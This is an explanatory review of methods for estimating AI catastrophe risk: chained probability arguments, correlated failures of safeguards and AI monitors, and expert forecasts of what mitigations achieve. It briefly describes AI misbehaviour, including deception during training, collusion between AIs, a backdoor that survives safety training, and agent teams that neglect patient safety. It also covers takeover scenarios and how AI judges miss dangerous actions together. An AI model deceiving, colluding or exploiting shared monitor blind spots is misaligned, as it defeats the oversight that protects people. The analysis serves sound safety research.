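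Applying the old factors to the new inside view would have given 3.8%. So a year of news about AI raised the estimate by less than half a percentage point, while the change of method raised it by more than 13. Robins admits that the 60% weight is largely arbitrary. The kind of average matters just as much, since averaging the log odds with the same weights gives about 5%. The superforecasters had also answered a different question, the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, which doesn't cover a loss of control that kills no one.

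### The multiple stage fallacy

Yudkowsky distrusts this style of reasoning. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, he criticises the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave each a 50% chance, which multiplies to 1 in 64, or about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. On Silver's figures, Trump had a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

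Yudkowsky blames such failures on three errors. People estimate the later stages without fully accounting for what they would have learned if the earlier ones had succeeded, which is hard to avoid because an imagined surprise changes our minds less than a real one. They treat stages as necessary when the outcome could happen without them. They also prefer middling probabilities, so anyone can push the product towards zero by listing more stages.

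A made-up model of the Trump case shows how much damage the first error can do. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Trump is a strong candidate who passes each stage 90% of the time, and a 70% chance that he is a weak one who passes each 40% of the time. Before the race, his average chance of passing any one stage is 55%, and multiplying that by itself six times gives 2.8%. The right answer is

0.3 × 0.9⁶ + 0.7 × 0.4⁶ ≈ 16%.

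A candidate who has passed four stages is almost certainly a strong one, and his chance of passing the last two is about 76%. A careful forecaster would have used a similar figure for those two stages from the start.

Soares thinks Carlsmith made the same mistake. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain will tend to put each step near 50%, which gives about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two. The number of steps is also partly a choice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) treats misaligned goals and power-seeking as separate claims, while Carlsmith's premise about alignment covers both.

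Soares's figures suggest that this isn't the main source of the disagreement. He got 77% with a three-step version of the argument and 69% with the six-step version. That eight-point difference is small compared with the gap of more than 60 points between him and Carlsmith. Carlsmith also tried three steps and again got about 5%, though if he tended to answer near 50% at each step, using fewer steps should have raised the result. This is fairly weak evidence, because he already knew his six-step answer and admits that he had grown used to thinking in those terms.

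The same bias can push an estimate upwards. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes how this happens when someone lists many separate routes to an event and slightly overestimates the probability of each. If ten independent routes each have a 1% chance, the event has just under a 10% chance. A forecaster who gives each route 5% because that seems modest will get about 40%.

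To counter the bias, Soares suggests also writing survival as a chain. Humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a competent research culture. If these have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%. Carlsmith finds the exercise helpful but doubts that survival requires all three, since a mediocre research community might still solve an easy problem. For any chain that leads to doom, one can likewise doubt that every step is required.

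### Is a longer chain worse?

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps is valid if each probability assumes the earlier steps happened. Yudkowsky's most extreme example of the fallacy was blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics works. In a reply added to *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Kaufman said that his probabilities were conditional but that he hadn't made this clear. One commenter recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's forecasting tournament team, broke questions down this way all the time.

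In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith replied that refusing to break a claim down has its own danger, because it can hide how many things have to be true at once. His answer to Soares gives the example of someone who predicts that on New Year's Day, shortly after winning the lottery, you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. That prediction requires several unlikely things to happen, and nobody should judge it as a whole by how vivid it sounds.

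When steps are linked, Carlsmith suggests making whatever links them a separate premise, such as whether Trump is a very effective campaigner. For AI, he suggests very rapid progress or general incompetence in how society responds. Other factors seem largely unrelated, such as how hard alignment is and when APS systems arrive. Looking for links between steps is a better guide than a rule about how many steps to use, though deciding which links matter takes judgment.

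Carlsmith's chain is now old enough to raise the problem that Silver faced. Someone who regards the premises about feasibility and incentives as settled would replace 65% and 80% with 100%, and the product would rise to 9.9%. But this leaves the later premises unchanged, even though we should also have learned something about them in the years when the early ones came true. What we learned could lower the later probabilities. Robins, for example, became more optimistic about people catching and stopping a misaligned AGI because recent incidents had caused alarm without causing a catastrophe.

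### Averaging over uncertain steps

A single figure for each step leaves out how unsure people are about it. Froolow, a forum writer, surveyed people who follow AI risk and built a model around a chain of steps like Carlsmith's. The model draws an answer at random for each step, multiplies the answers, and repeats this many times to produce a range of risks. About a third of the runs gave a risk below 1%, while 7.6% gave a risk above 35%.

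Froolow summarised the spread with the geometric mean of the odds, multiplying all *n* odds together, taking the *n*th root and converting the result back into a probability. This gave 1.6%, compared with 9.65% for the ordinary average.

A commenter objected that the geometric mean leads to bad decisions. Suppose your chance of winning a game is either 1% or 49%, and you think both are equally likely. Your overall chance is 25%, so a bet that pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose is worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives a chance of about 9%, so you would expect to lose $11 on average and turn the bet down.

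The objection is right if the spread describes how dangerous our world might turn out to be. If it only describes disagreement among people estimating the same chance, a geometric mean is a reasonable way to combine their estimates, as the commenter accepted. A government deciding how much to spend is in the gambler's position, so the ordinary average is more useful to it.

Another problem with drawing each step separately is that it lowers the average estimate if the same people are pessimistic about every step. Suppose half the respondents answer 90% to all six steps and the other half answer 10%. If we multiply each respondent's own answers together, the results average about 27%. If we shuffle the answers between respondents before multiplying, the average falls to 1.6%, because most of the simulated forecasters are optimistic about some steps and pessimistic about others.

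Froolow cared more about the spread than about any average, and the commenter largely agreed. Like Lohn's triplets, the spread helps show when research could be worth more than another safeguard. In Froolow's case, this is because a few of the possible worlds may account for most of the danger.

### Routes outside the chain

Mikołaj Sienicki and Krzysztof Sienicki object to using one product for every kind of AI catastrophe. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, they point out that if risk were capability times autonomy times access and so on, a system with no autonomy would pose no risk, even though a terrorist could still use it. They instead give each pathway to catastrophe its own function. The function for a misaligned AI acting alone includes its autonomy, persistence and strategic skill, while the one for misuse drops these and adds how harmful the user's aims are. Organisational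 failure and competition between developers also have their own functions.

They keep these functions apart from the probabilities, because the pathways overlap. Competition can weaken a company's safeguards, for example, and a terrorist's AI can also be misaligned. To avoid counting anything twice, they divide the total by whether a civilisation-scale catastrophe happens:

existential risk = P(catastrophe) × P(permanent loss given catastrophe) + P(permanent loss without catastrophe).

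"Permanent loss" includes every existential outcome, not just extinction. The last term covers gradual changes, such as institutions handing over so many decisions to AI that people can no longer take them back. Carlsmith thinks nearly every AI takeover scenario involves a trillion dollars of damage, but a slow handover in a prosperous society might not cause that much.

Splitting the risk this way also shows why one factor can get worse while the total risk falls. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% and 30% of catastrophes would be permanent, so the chance of a permanent loss is 3%. A new measure prevents most of the recoverable catastrophes and a few of the permanent ones, which lowers the chance of catastrophe to 4.5% and the chance of a permanent loss to 2.5%. More than half of the remaining catastrophes would now be permanent, even though both risks have fallen. Sienicki and Sienicki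 identify what Carlsmith's chain could be missing, but they don't estimate any of the terms, so they don't show that 5% is too low.

In *We made a map of the doom debate*, Herrington describes a project at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, that tried to cover every possibility with an interactive tree. Each branch splits the possible worlds into those where a claim is true and those where it isn't. The splits concern whether AI makes the catastrophe more likely, whether most of the danger comes from one AI or several, whether a single dangerous AI has an internal model of the danger, and whether it expects the harm. At the end of each branch, users enter the chance of catastrophe in that kind of world. The total is the average of these chances, weighted by how likely each kind of world is.

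This tree structure doesn't push the answer towards zero. If a user leaves every setting at 50%, the tree gives 50% however many branches it has, whereas a chain of six steps at 50% gives 1.6%. Answers near 50% still bias the total towards 50%, but adding branches doesn't increase that bias.

The website can show which change of mind would affect a user's total the most, and can identify two people's main disagreement. In Herrington's example, one person gives a 10% chance of catastrophe in worlds with several dangerous AIs and another gives 15%. If the first person accepted 15%, their total would rise by 2.2 percentage points. The rise is less than five points because the first person thinks such worlds are only about 44% likely.

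Branches that cover every possible world aren't necessarily useful. Commenters on the project doubted that an AI's internal model of the danger matters much, and said it left out questions about the speed of progress, current alignment techniques and the chance of a treaty. But the exercise did lead the team to a route they hadn't thought much about, in which an otherwise aligned AI causes a catastrophe by mistake. They realised they had been assuming that a dangerous AI would want the harm it caused.

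### Accounting for every exit

A chain can be made as complete as a tree by recording what happens when each premise fails. Carlsmith's probabilities divide the future like this:

| Where the chain stops | Probability |
|---|---|
| No feasible APS systems by 2070 | 35% |
| Weak incentives to build them | 13% |
| Alignment isn't much harder | 31.2% |
| No trillion-dollar damage from power-seeking | 7.3% |
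| Humanity doesn't permanently lose power | 8.1% |
| The loss isn't an existential catastrophe | 0.3% |
| All six premises hold | 5.1% |

The first six rows are exits from the chain. Multiplying the premises treats all of them as safe, but the full calculation is

p(doom) = 5.1% + the sum, over all exits, of P(exit) × P(doom anyway given that exit).

In the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith said he would probably add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't quite fit the premises. That implies an average chance of doom of 1% to 2% across the exits, which may be too small. He and Soares discussed cases in which developers deploy a dangerous system by accident, build one out of curiosity, or fail even though alignment is easy. If developers had a 10% chance of failing when alignment isn't much harder, that exit alone would add 3.1 percentage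 points.

A chain is complete when the probabilities of its exits and its final outcome add up to 100% and each exit has its own estimate of doom, including doom from misuse if the total is meant to cover it. A complete chain can still contain wrong estimates. To find overlooked routes to catastrophe, researchers could collect detailed scenarios from people who didn't help build the chain and check where each scenario leaves it. If many leave through exits that the forecaster rated as almost safe, the estimates of doom for those exits are too low.

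Another test could measure the bias that worries Yudkowsky. Researchers would randomly assign forecasters to see a three-step version of an argument, a six-step version, or only the question. All three describe the same event, so the groups' average estimates should roughly agree. If the six-step group gave far lower estimates than the others, the number of steps would be lowering them.

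## Do safeguards fail independently?

Safeguards can depend on one another, just as the steps of an argument can. Multiplying their failure rates gives the chance that they all fail only if the failure of one does not make the others more likely to fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, where a catastrophe requires all ten to fail. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the safeguards add nothing.

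So someone who knew every safeguard's failure rate exactly could still be wrong about the combined risk by a factor of a billion.

### Seven techniques and their shared weaknesses

Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses in seven alignment techniques, which try to make an AI system safe through its training or design:

- **Human feedback (RLHF):** people rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely.
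- **AI feedback (RLAIF):** another AI gives the ratings, following written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong generalisation:** a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the model will outdo its supervisor.
- **Debate:** two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a human judge picks the winner.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find the internal activity that goes with concepts such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken it.
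- **Scientist AI:** developers build a system that explains things and answers questions but doesn't act on goals of its own.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, and a stronger system learns from the combined result.

They then considered seven conditions that could make a technique fail. In the table, "yes" means the technique is prone to failing under that condition.

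| Technique | High cost | Extreme or sudden progress | Early deception | Collusion between AIs | Emergent misalignment | Answers hard to judge | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
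| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

"Early deception" means a model starts pretending to share its developers' aims early in its development. "Emergent misalignment" means training a model on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave much more widely. "Bad generalisation" means a model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

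The three cheapest techniques also have the most similar weaknesses. AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same six, and human feedback has five of those, so a company that used all three would still have five conditions under which they could all fail at once. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap to the standard training process that all three rely on, and to the assumption that judging an answer is easier than producing it.

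Debate and representation engineering share only one failure mode, bad generalisation, so Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them. But they knew of no highly capable general system trained by debate, so debate's practical value is uncertain. Scientist AI differs most from the other techniques. It is the only one that avoids bad generalisation, and the table gives it only one definite weakness, its competitive disadvantage. Such a system would probably be much less capable than its rivals for the foreseeable future, so a company in a race has little reason to build one. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might build one instead.

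All of this is based on judgment, and the judgments aren't entirely consistent. For example, the table lists neither deception nor collusion as a weakness of iterated amplification, but according to the accompanying discussion, AI systems working on separate subtasks might do both. Counting both would raise its number of weaknesses from two to four.

A "yes" in the table also doesn't show how likely the condition is, or how often the technique would fail under it. Two techniques that share six very rare problems could be a safer pair than two that share one common problem. Dung and Mai deliberately chose general conditions that could affect many techniques, which makes overlap easier to find. They also left out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance, which they expect to add useful variety. The table is therefore a good guide to where joint failures might come from, but nobody can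 calculate their probability from it.

There is some experimental evidence that training methods can fail together. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 study in which Hubinger and colleagues planted a "backdoor" in a model, a hidden trigger that made it misbehave. Human feedback, training on examples of good behaviour and adversarial training could all fail to remove it, even in combination.

### Common causes

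Nuclear engineers have long faced this problem. A reactor may have several emergency pumps so that one can break without harm, but a design flaw or maintenance mistake could disable all of them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls this a common-cause failure, meaning that several components fail "from shared root causes". The IAEA's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) reports that most risk assessments completed around that time had found that such failures contributed significantly to the frequency of reactor core damage.

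The simplest way to include them in a calculation is the beta-factor model. Beta (β) is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause affecting all the components. If *n* safeguards each fail with probability *p*, then

probability that all fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ.

The βp term is the probability that a shared cause makes all the safeguards fail together, and adding more copies can't reduce it. The other term is the probability that they all fail separately.

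Suppose each safeguard fails 10% of the time and a tenth of those failures have a shared cause. The shared cause then strikes 1% of the time, and each safeguard fails for its own reasons another 9% of the time. Two safeguards fail together with probability

0.01 + 0.09² = 1.81%.

| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
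| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.00% |

Even a fairly small shared cause of failure accounts for most of the total risk by the third safeguard, and the risk never falls below 1%. *SAGE* (2026), a proposed framework for AI guardrails, proves the same point in general. If the shared part of the risk is above the target, improving individual safeguards can't meet the target, so developers have to reduce the shared part.

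Adding a different kind of safeguard can therefore reduce risk more than adding a stronger copy of an existing one. The three safeguards in the table all fail together 1.07% of the time. Adding a fourth of the same kind that fails only from the shared cause would lower that risk to 1%. Adding one that fails half the time, but for unrelated reasons, would lower it to about 0.54%.

It is hard to know whether two safeguards would fail for unrelated reasons. The IAEA warns that components of different designs can contain identical parts, though analysts usually treat fully diverse components as safe from common causes of failure. Similarly, two AI monitors from different companies might have been trained on much of the same text.

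The figure of 0.1 comes from engineering too. The IAEA suggests it as a presumably conservative starting value for finding which groups of components need closer study. It also roughly matches the chemical industry's allowance for two relief valves failing together. Neither is a reason to expect the same value for AI.

### Cases that are hard for everyone

Safeguards can fail together even if they share no parts, because some cases are hard for all of them. Suppose a monitor misses 2% of problems in easy cases and 18% in hard ones, and half the cases are hard. It misses 10% overall. Now add another monitor with the same record, and assume that within each kind of case the two err independently. They both miss

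0.5 × 0.02² + 0.5 × 0.18² = 1.64%,

well above the 1% that comes from multiplying their averages. Extra monitors still help here, unlike in the beta-factor model, but in hard cases each one leaves 18% of the remaining misses instead of 10%.

Software engineers once hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) recounts how John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this with 27 independently written programs. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem. Two studies from 2026 repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and also found that their failures overlapped substantially.

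Ghanem proposes measuring the problem with a coincident-failure ratio, which is the observed rate of joint failure divided by the rate expected if the safeguards were independent. The ratio is 1.64 for the monitors above. A ratio of 1 means independence, and a ratio below 1 is better than independence because each safeguard tends to succeed where the other fails.

### Shared mistakes between language models

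Many proposed safeguards use one AI model to check another, so it matters whether models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking among the wrong answers at random would give 33%. For 349 models on another set of questions, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice.

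Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even after accounting for which company built them. When models graded other models, they overrated those less accurate than themselves, because a grader accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one.

The 60% figure is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It doesn't measure how often both are wrong, but it does suggest that many of their errors have the same cause.

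Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers. They used a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy, since two very accurate models will agree on most questions. More capable models made more similar mistakes. AI judges also scored models higher when they were more similar to the judge, even when accuracy was held constant. The similarity measure came from multiple-choice tests, and the study couldn't show that similarity caused the favouritism. But if the trend has continued, AI oversight could be becoming less independent as people rely on it more.

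They also mention two safeguards that turned out less different than intended. Researchers had proposed "unlearning", which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, to complement training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Later work found that the two functioned similarly.

Using several companies' models helps less than one might hope. Ghanem lists six things that two AI systems can share:

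- training data;
- a common ancestor model;
- training methods and vendor;
- surrounding software and instructions;
- the type of check, such as a learned judgment or a formal proof;
- the standard they check against.

Switching vendors addresses the third and part of the second. But if the written safety rules are wrong, checkers from ten vendors could all correctly report that a system follows them.

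More recent models show the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

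9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

These were often subtle questions of language, and a monitor looking for blatant sabotage might do much better. But the items people disagreed on accounted for only a small part of the lost accuracy. Some cases seem to be hard for the models but not for people, so adding a human reviewer could still improve a panel of AI judges.

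The closest test of real safeguards is *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), which measured checks that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action. On 560 actions that the checks should have blocked, two AI judges each missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would miss 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%, a coincident-failure ratio of about 4.7. The beta-factor model gives that result only if nearly half of each judge's misses have a shared cause, compared with a tenth in the worked example. When a check based on fixed rules was paired with one of those judges, both missed 1.3% of the actions, close to the 1.4% expected under independence.

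Yang also compared what different checks add to a panel of three AI judges. Across the four possible panels, the rules caught a total of 86 dangerous actions that the panel had missed, while a fourth AI judge caught 22. These counts treat an action as missed if a check only referred it to a person. If referrals count as catches, the figures are 31 and 21. This is some evidence for using different kinds of safeguard, but the rules missed more than half of the dangerous actions in an area they weren't written for, so using a different kind of check isn't enough by itself. The sample was also too small to establish that the rules and judges were independent, and nobody in the test was adapting to the checks, as a real opponent would.

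### When other agents are present

All these measurements assume that a safeguard works as well alongside other safeguards as it does alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents can become less careful when they work in a team.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Srinivasan and colleagues gave the job either to a single agent or to a manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote the program. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and 5 or less for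 two weaker ones.

The teams seem to have suffered from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to someone else. The Mythos Preview teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients, and try to fix the harm once they noticed it. Across all five models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap.

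In another task, models had to recommend news articles without promoting misinformation. The gaps ranged from 3 to 17 points, and diffusion of responsibility explained them less well. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap this time, so a model's result on one task was a poor predictor of its result on the other.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried having coders review each other's work, appointing separate reviewers, and telling reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system, but none of these extra checks consistently closed the gap. The best results came from making one agent responsible for the safety of the finished program, with authority to change any part of it, and having the manager write a shared safety document. The document probably helped by making agents' decisions more cautious, since it hardly changed how often they tested the program or found problems.

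The multiplied estimate can also be wrong because adding a safeguard changes the separate failure rates, which is a different problem from shared blind spots. Suppose a checker misses 10% of problems when working alone but 30% when a colleague is also checking. Even if their misses were independent, two such checkers would together miss 9% (30% × 30%), so adding the second would barely help.

The study is a good reason to be suspicious of failure rates that a developer measured for each safeguard alone, but it doesn't show that every safeguard behaves as its agents did. Most of those agents were programmers with their own parts of the job to finish, and a monitor with no other task may stay alert. All the models also came from Anthropic.

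### What to measure

The most useful measurement would be for researchers to run every safeguard on the same set of cases, including models in which they had planted problems, and record which safeguards failed on each case. They could then report the coincident-failure ratio for each pair of safeguards and the joint failure rate for the whole stack. Sorting the cases by difficulty would help separate shared causes from cases that are simply hard, although Yang found that the answer depended heavily on how one measured difficulty.

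A few thousand cases would be enough to detect a large shared cause. If three safeguards each fail 10% of the time, researchers should expect about 3 joint failures in 3,000 cases if the failures are independent, and about 32 under the beta-factor example. But if they see no joint failures in *n* cases, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Confirming a rate below one in ten billion would take about 30 billion cases with no joint failures, so any claim that the risk is that small has to rest on an argument about why the safeguards are independent.

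The same test would have to be repeated under other conditions:

- with the safeguards working together as they would in practice, to see whether any of them becomes less careful;
- with successive generations of models, to see whether the shared part grows with ability;
- with authorised testers who try to defeat the whole stack, because an opponent can look for cases where everything fails at once.

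Tests can't cover every cause of failure that turns up in real use, so developers also need records of what goes wrong. The nuclear industry already keeps such records. Staff at Idaho National Laboratory search plants' failure reports for events with a common cause, code them in a standard way and use them to estimate inputs to risk models, according to guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An AI version would need companies to report near misses in which several safeguards failed and one held. Companies would also need to report how often each safeguard was used, so that failure rates could be calculated.

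## What is known about how much each measure reduces the risk

The product formula requires the share of catastrophic risk that remains after each measure is applied. Nobody has observed that share for any measure, because no AI catastrophe has happened, with or without one. Researchers can measure narrower things, such as how often two AI judges miss the same dangerous action, but estimates of the share rest on weaker evidence. The strongest kind is an experiment on one step towards a catastrophe, such as a test of whether AI helps novices make a virus. Expert group forecasts of the risk with and without a measure are weaker, and one person's estimates are weaker still. A poll about which measures work doesn't give a fraction.

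### Expert forecasts of biological risk

The clearest group forecast of a measure's effect comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. It then asked how their estimates would change under various assumptions about large language models (LLMs).

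| Assumption | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and DNA screening | 0.4% |

The last row assumes that AI companies protect their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and that the law makes companies selling synthetic DNA check their customers and orders. The right comparison is with the 1.25% above it, so the remaining fraction is

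0.4 / 1.25 = 0.32.

Dividing by the better-known 1.5% would give 0.27, but that figure assumes a different AI capability.

The reduction is proportionally larger if we count only the risk that AI adds, which falls from 0.95 percentage points to 0.1, a remaining fraction of about 0.11. This calculation assumes that the measures don't change the original 0.3%, though DNA screening would probably also stop some attackers who don't use AI. Both fractions are also ratios of medians, and the expert who gave the median answer to one question may not have given the median answer to the other.

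Conditional answers like these may be a poor guide to what forecasters will believe once the condition comes true. Most of the experts expected AI to reach these capabilities between 2030 and 2040, but within months the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched top virologists on the troubleshooting test. The experts' own figures then implied a risk of about 1.5% for 2028. But when the institute later surveyed 77 forecasters about a slightly broader event, the median was again 0.3%. This doesn't necessarily mean the first group was wrong, because the two groups contained different people and may have expected different safeguards. The 0.4% is also a conditional answer, so it should be treated with the same caution.

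### A trial in the laboratory

The later survey accompanied a randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. In mid-2025, Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use LLMs, some with their biological safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues compared the results with forecasters' predictions in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

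| | Success with internet only | Success with internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters' median | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst, which is a reason for caution about surveys that rely only on subject experts. But the actual success rates are based on about five successes in one group and four in the other. A rough 95% range for the effect of LLMs runs from nine percentage points worse to six points better, so LLMs could have nearly doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it.

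When the forecasters learned the results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also estimated the risk if a repeat with newer models found a bigger effect. Their median estimate was 0.7% if a quarter of the LLM group succeeded and 1.3% if half did.

These answers can be used to convert a laboratory result into a rough estimate of risk. Suppose a future trial found that half of novices succeed with an unprotected model and a quarter with a protected one. The risk would fall from 1.3% to 0.7%, so the safeguards would have a remaining fraction of about 0.54. The success rates would come from an experiment, but the risks assigned to them would still be forecasts. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* similarly uses historical cases and expert judgment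 to convert capability test results into an estimate of the risk of an attack by one person.

The fraction would also depend on which models the trial used. In mid-2025 the LLMs gave no measurable help, so a safeguard had nothing to prevent. The same safeguard could matter a great deal on a model that can teach a novice to make a virus.

### From pandemics to loss of control

The 0.32 figure doesn't apply to loss of control. An attacker who wants to build a virus usually needs DNA, which companies sell, so screening their orders is an obvious way to intervene. For AI takeover, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a "notable lack of concrete, step-by-step processes" leading from today's systems to a threat to humanity. Jailbreak protections are also designed to stop users from misusing a model, but a misaligned model may cause harm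 without being asked.

The fraction may not hold for extinction by pandemic either. Screening might stop most people who could start an epidemic that kills 100,000 but few of those who could start one that kills billions, because the most capable attackers are also the most likely to evade it.

Estimates of loss-of-control risk usually compare broad strategies rather than single measures. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) sorts strategies by the political will they need and the time they would give researchers for safety work.

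| Plan | Political will | Time or resources for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years, with slow and controlled progress |
| B | The US government secures a lead | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading company spends its lead on safety | 2–9 months |
| D | Hardly any support within the company | A small team with limited computing power |

Under Plan C, the company would use its few months to get AI systems ready to take over the safety work, even if the handover was rough. The framework also includes a Plan E, which assumes even less political will.

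Any difference in risk between these plans is a judgment about whole futures that nobody has observed. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of AI takeover at 40% under Plan D and 20% under Plan C. The company in Plan C has a few months' lead, but it also cares more about safety, has more people working on it and will probably listen to them. The remaining fraction of 0.5 reflects all these differences together, not just the lead, and it depends on how hard the forecaster thinks alignment is.

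When both estimates come from one person, some errors may cancel in the ratio. If the forecaster is too pessimistic about alignment, both estimates may be too high by a similar factor, and the ratio could still be about right. But a mistake about how much researchers can learn in nine months would distort the ratio, and asking the same person about Plan B as well wouldn't reveal it. Similar ratios from several people who disagreed about alignment would be better evidence, provided they hadn't all learned their views from each other.

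### Why a ranking yields no fraction

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 measures that AI developers could take. The experts said how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democracy, biased decisions, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information drew the most agreement, 70–91% depending on the risk. Pre-release risk assessments drew 70–86%, and independent pre-release audits drew 62–87%.

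These percentages show how many experts agree that a measure reduces risk, not how large they think the reduction is. Suppose every expert thinks that incident reporting removes 2% of some risk, while half of them think that restricting a model's abilities removes 60% and the other half think it removes none. Reporting then gets 100% agreement and restrictions get 50%, even though the experts' average estimate for restrictions is 30%, which is 15 times their estimate for reporting.

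Incident reports reduce risk only if someone acts on them. Uuk and colleagues told the experts to assume legal requirements, good execution and competent regulators, so the answers describe how each measure would work under those favorable conditions. Only 7.9% of the experts worked in industry, and people there might have had more to say about execution. At least 91% of the experts thought each measure was technically feasible, so feasibility hardly helps to choose between them. The four risks the experts were asked about did not include loss of control.

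The survey is useful for deciding which measures deserve closer study. Estimating the fraction by which a measure reduces the risk requires asking for a probability with and without the measure. The MIT survey of 272 experts did this, but only for its "pragmatic mitigations" as a group. *AI risk and policy forecasts from Metaculus and FLI* describes an earlier workshop that combined scenarios with probability forecasts to look for the policies that would most reduce existential risk from misaligned AI.

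### Learning about large losses from small ones

AI models can answer such questions much more cheaply than people can. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, launched in September 2026, collects weekly forecasts from four leading models, which search the web, read sources and submit probabilities with short reasons. At launch, their median estimate of the chance that an AI catastrophe kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 6%, with estimates ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%.

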